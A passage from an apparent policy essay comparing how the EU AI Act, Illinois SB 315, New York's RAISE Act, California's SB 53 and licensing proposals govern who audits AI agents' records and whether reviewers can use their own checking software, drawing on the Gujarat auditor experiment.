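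Source code is harder to get because the authority must need it to assess whether the system meets the high-risk requirements, and must already have tried tests and audits based on the provider's data and documents, or found them insufficient. The rule covers the AI system's source code, which may not include a separate checker that the provider wrote.

Article 74 extends the EU's general rules for inspecting products to AI systems. Those rules let inspectors obtain a product under a false identity and reverse-engineer it. They could therefore study an agent with their own tools, much as Contag and colleagues studied Volkswagen's engine software. An inspector who signs up as an ordinary customer can also test the agent without alerting its operator.

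The 2026 regulation gives further powers to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. The Office supervises most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose AI model, and systems that belong to very large online platforms and search engines. Its officials may enter a company's premises in the EU, copy data and records in any form, and seal records during an inspection. The Office can also order a company to preserve data. A company that refuses an inspection faces a daily penalty of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover.

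The Act doesn't expressly entitle anyone to use their own checking software. But an official who can copy the record hardly needs that right, because nobody can stop them from running another checker on the copy. An authority that accepts remote access instead of a copy is in a weaker position, because when it uses a provider's programming interface, as Article 74 allows, it sees only what the interface returns.

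The regulation also lets the AI Office appoint independent outside auditors and recover its enforcement costs from a company that broke the rules, so a company may end up paying for an auditor it didn't choose. Some high-risk systems under the Office's supervision need an outside assessment before they go on sale. The Commission picks the assessor, but the provider pays it directly. This resembles random assignment in Gujarat more than central payment, although a provider gains less from paying an assessor it can't replace.

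All these powers belong to public authorities. A private reviewer such as the one in Calder's dispute can only complain to an authority and hope that it investigates. But under Article 77, public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can ask the authority to organise technical tests if documents don't settle whether somebody violated those rights. The authority must closely involve the body that asked for the tests.

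### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois has gone further than other American states. Its SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires annual outside audits of large frontier developers. These are companies with yearly revenue above $500 million that develop models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (Cooley, 2026). The audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later.

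The developer has to retain the auditors, so it chooses and presumably pays them, as factories did under Gujarat's old system. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the law requires auditors to have proven competence, including technical expertise in AI safety, and to follow generally accepted auditing standards. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) mentions screening for conflicts of interest. The software distributor Carahsoft describes an independent auditor as one with no financial interest in the developer.

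That test would exclude an auditor who owns shares in the company, but it can't exclude one who hopes to be hired again next year, because that would rule out every auditor a developer could hire. The hope of being hired again was the main incentive for auditors to cheat in Gujarat, where they also needed certificates and technical qualifications.

Publication may help, because an auditor who approves a company shortly before a public failure will find it hard to win other clients. According to Carahsoft, a summary and a redacted report must be published within 30 days, and Illinois's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive the report. But Gujarat's regulator also received every audit, and did little with them because it didn't believe them. Illinois could learn how far to trust its reports by having a second auditor repeat a sample of the audits.

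The auditor checks whether the developer has followed the law's rules on safety frameworks, which are companies' published plans for managing catastrophic risks. The auditor might therefore never look at individual agents' records unless the developer's framework relies on them, for example because the developer has promised to monitor agents that do its research.

Wilson Sonsini reports that the developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it publishes. This right covers materials, so whether the auditor can check them with other software depends on the form they arrive in. An auditor who receives the original log files can run any program on them. If the developer offers only a search page on one of its own computers, the two sides may disagree about whether the original files are "reasonably necessary".

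### New York and California

Davis Wright Tremaine notes that neither New York's RAISE Act nor California's SB 53 requires an independent audit. Both focus on what large developers must disclose. The Paypers reports in *New York RAISE Act* (2026) that New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. California's law has been in force since January 2026 and allows 15 days for reporting. Under either law, a developer may invite outside evaluators, but they get only the access it agrees to give.

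California's law protects whistleblowers, but New York's doesn't. Like Illinois, California requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel. An employee who saw a colleague rewrite and re-sign a log could report tampering that no checker could detect from the file.

| Law | When its main duties start | Who chooses the reviewer | Can the reviewer use their own checker? |
|---|---|---|---|
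| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | December 2027 or August 2028 | A public authority | In practice yes, for officials who can copy the records |
| Illinois SB 315 | Audits from 2028 | The developer | Only if the materials include the original files |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | The law requires no audit | No entitlement |
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | The law requires no audit | No entitlement |

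Switzerland's internet voting rules, which required auditors to use technical aids independent of the voting system, addressed the question more directly than any of these. The three state laws would give Calder's reviewer nothing even if the dispute took place in America, because Calder is not a frontier developer.

### Licensed or assigned auditors

Some people want governments to decide who may act as an auditor. *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposes that governments license private regulators and require AI companies to buy their services. Each company would choose its regulator, but the government could withdraw the licence of one that did poor work.

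A licence can keep out people who lack the skills, and auditors who hold one risk losing it. The Gujarat experiment suggests that licensing isn't enough, because every auditor in it had a certificate from the regulator. Auditors have little reason to fear losing a certificate if nobody repeats their measurements.

The United States also licenses financial auditors without assigning them to companies. After a series of accounting scandals, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created a body that decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and fines them. Duflo and colleagues note that three former heads of the American securities regulator wanted companies to change auditors at fixed intervals, but Congress didn't adopt the idea. In 2013 the researchers knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed outside auditors' incentives.

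Anthropic's proposal for a federal law would not require a licence. Politico published the confidential draft on 16 October 2026, and safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic conceded that the wording of this provision was "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it, so it isn't clear whether the Illinois audits would survive.

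One practical argument against licensing now is that few people can do the work. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, the technology trade group CCIA objected to SB 315, arguing that no credible system of independent AI auditors exists yet. A demanding licence might shrink the supply further and could exclude small organisations such as METR, which has negotiated its own access to AI companies. The shortage is a weaker argument against having a public body assign the reviewer, because even if only five firms could audit a frontier developer, the body could still choose among them.

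The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), founded by OpenAI's former policy adviser Miles Brundage, focuses on how thorough an audit should be. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage and colleagues call for outside experts to verify companies' safety and security claims, with deep and secure access to information the companies don't publish. They define four assurance levels, from a time-limited audit to continuous checking that would remain reliable even if the company tried to deceive the auditor.

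With such a scale, readers would know how much an audit could have found. A report at the lowest level might rest on documents and tools from the company, and readers would know to discount it. At the highest level, an auditor could hardly rely on the company's own checker. But an auditor who fears losing the client may write a lenient report even after using the best methods available, so rules on appointment and payment would still be needed.

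### Whether customers will demand outside checking

Developers of recording tools often expect the market to solve the problem without a law. Kuan, for example, claims that vendors adopt halo-record because it helps them close deals. Brundage has similarly suggested that business customers, insurers and investors could push AI companies to accept audits.

Gujarat also had a market for audits, where factories bought the reports they needed to satisfy the regulator. A favourable report was worth more to them than an accurate one, and an auditor who skipped the measurements could charge less. If Calder buys a review to get a certificate it can show hospitals, it has the same reasons to prefer a cheap and lenient reviewer.

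The incentives improve when the customer chooses the reviewer. A hospital about to trust Calder's agent with its budget wants to hear about faults, and so does an insurer that would have to cover the losses. But a small hospital may have little bargaining power and may be unable to tell a strict review from a lenient one. An association that buys for 200 hospitals could insist on a particular reviewer and track which reviewers' approvals later proved wrong. Customers also have the most influence before they sign. Once Calder and the hospital are disputing €40,000, Calder has no sale left to win from that hospital and may have a good reason to refuse the reviewer access.

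The reviewer in their dispute is already better placed than an auditor under SB 315, because both sides agreed on her and Calder can't replace her alone. The hospital's next contract could require Calder to keep the complete original record for several years and hand it over within ten days of a complaint. It could also have the association name the reviewer, let her use any checker she liked, and require each side to pay half of a fixed fee before she reported. Calder would have to accept these terms before it knew which of its records somebody would want to see.
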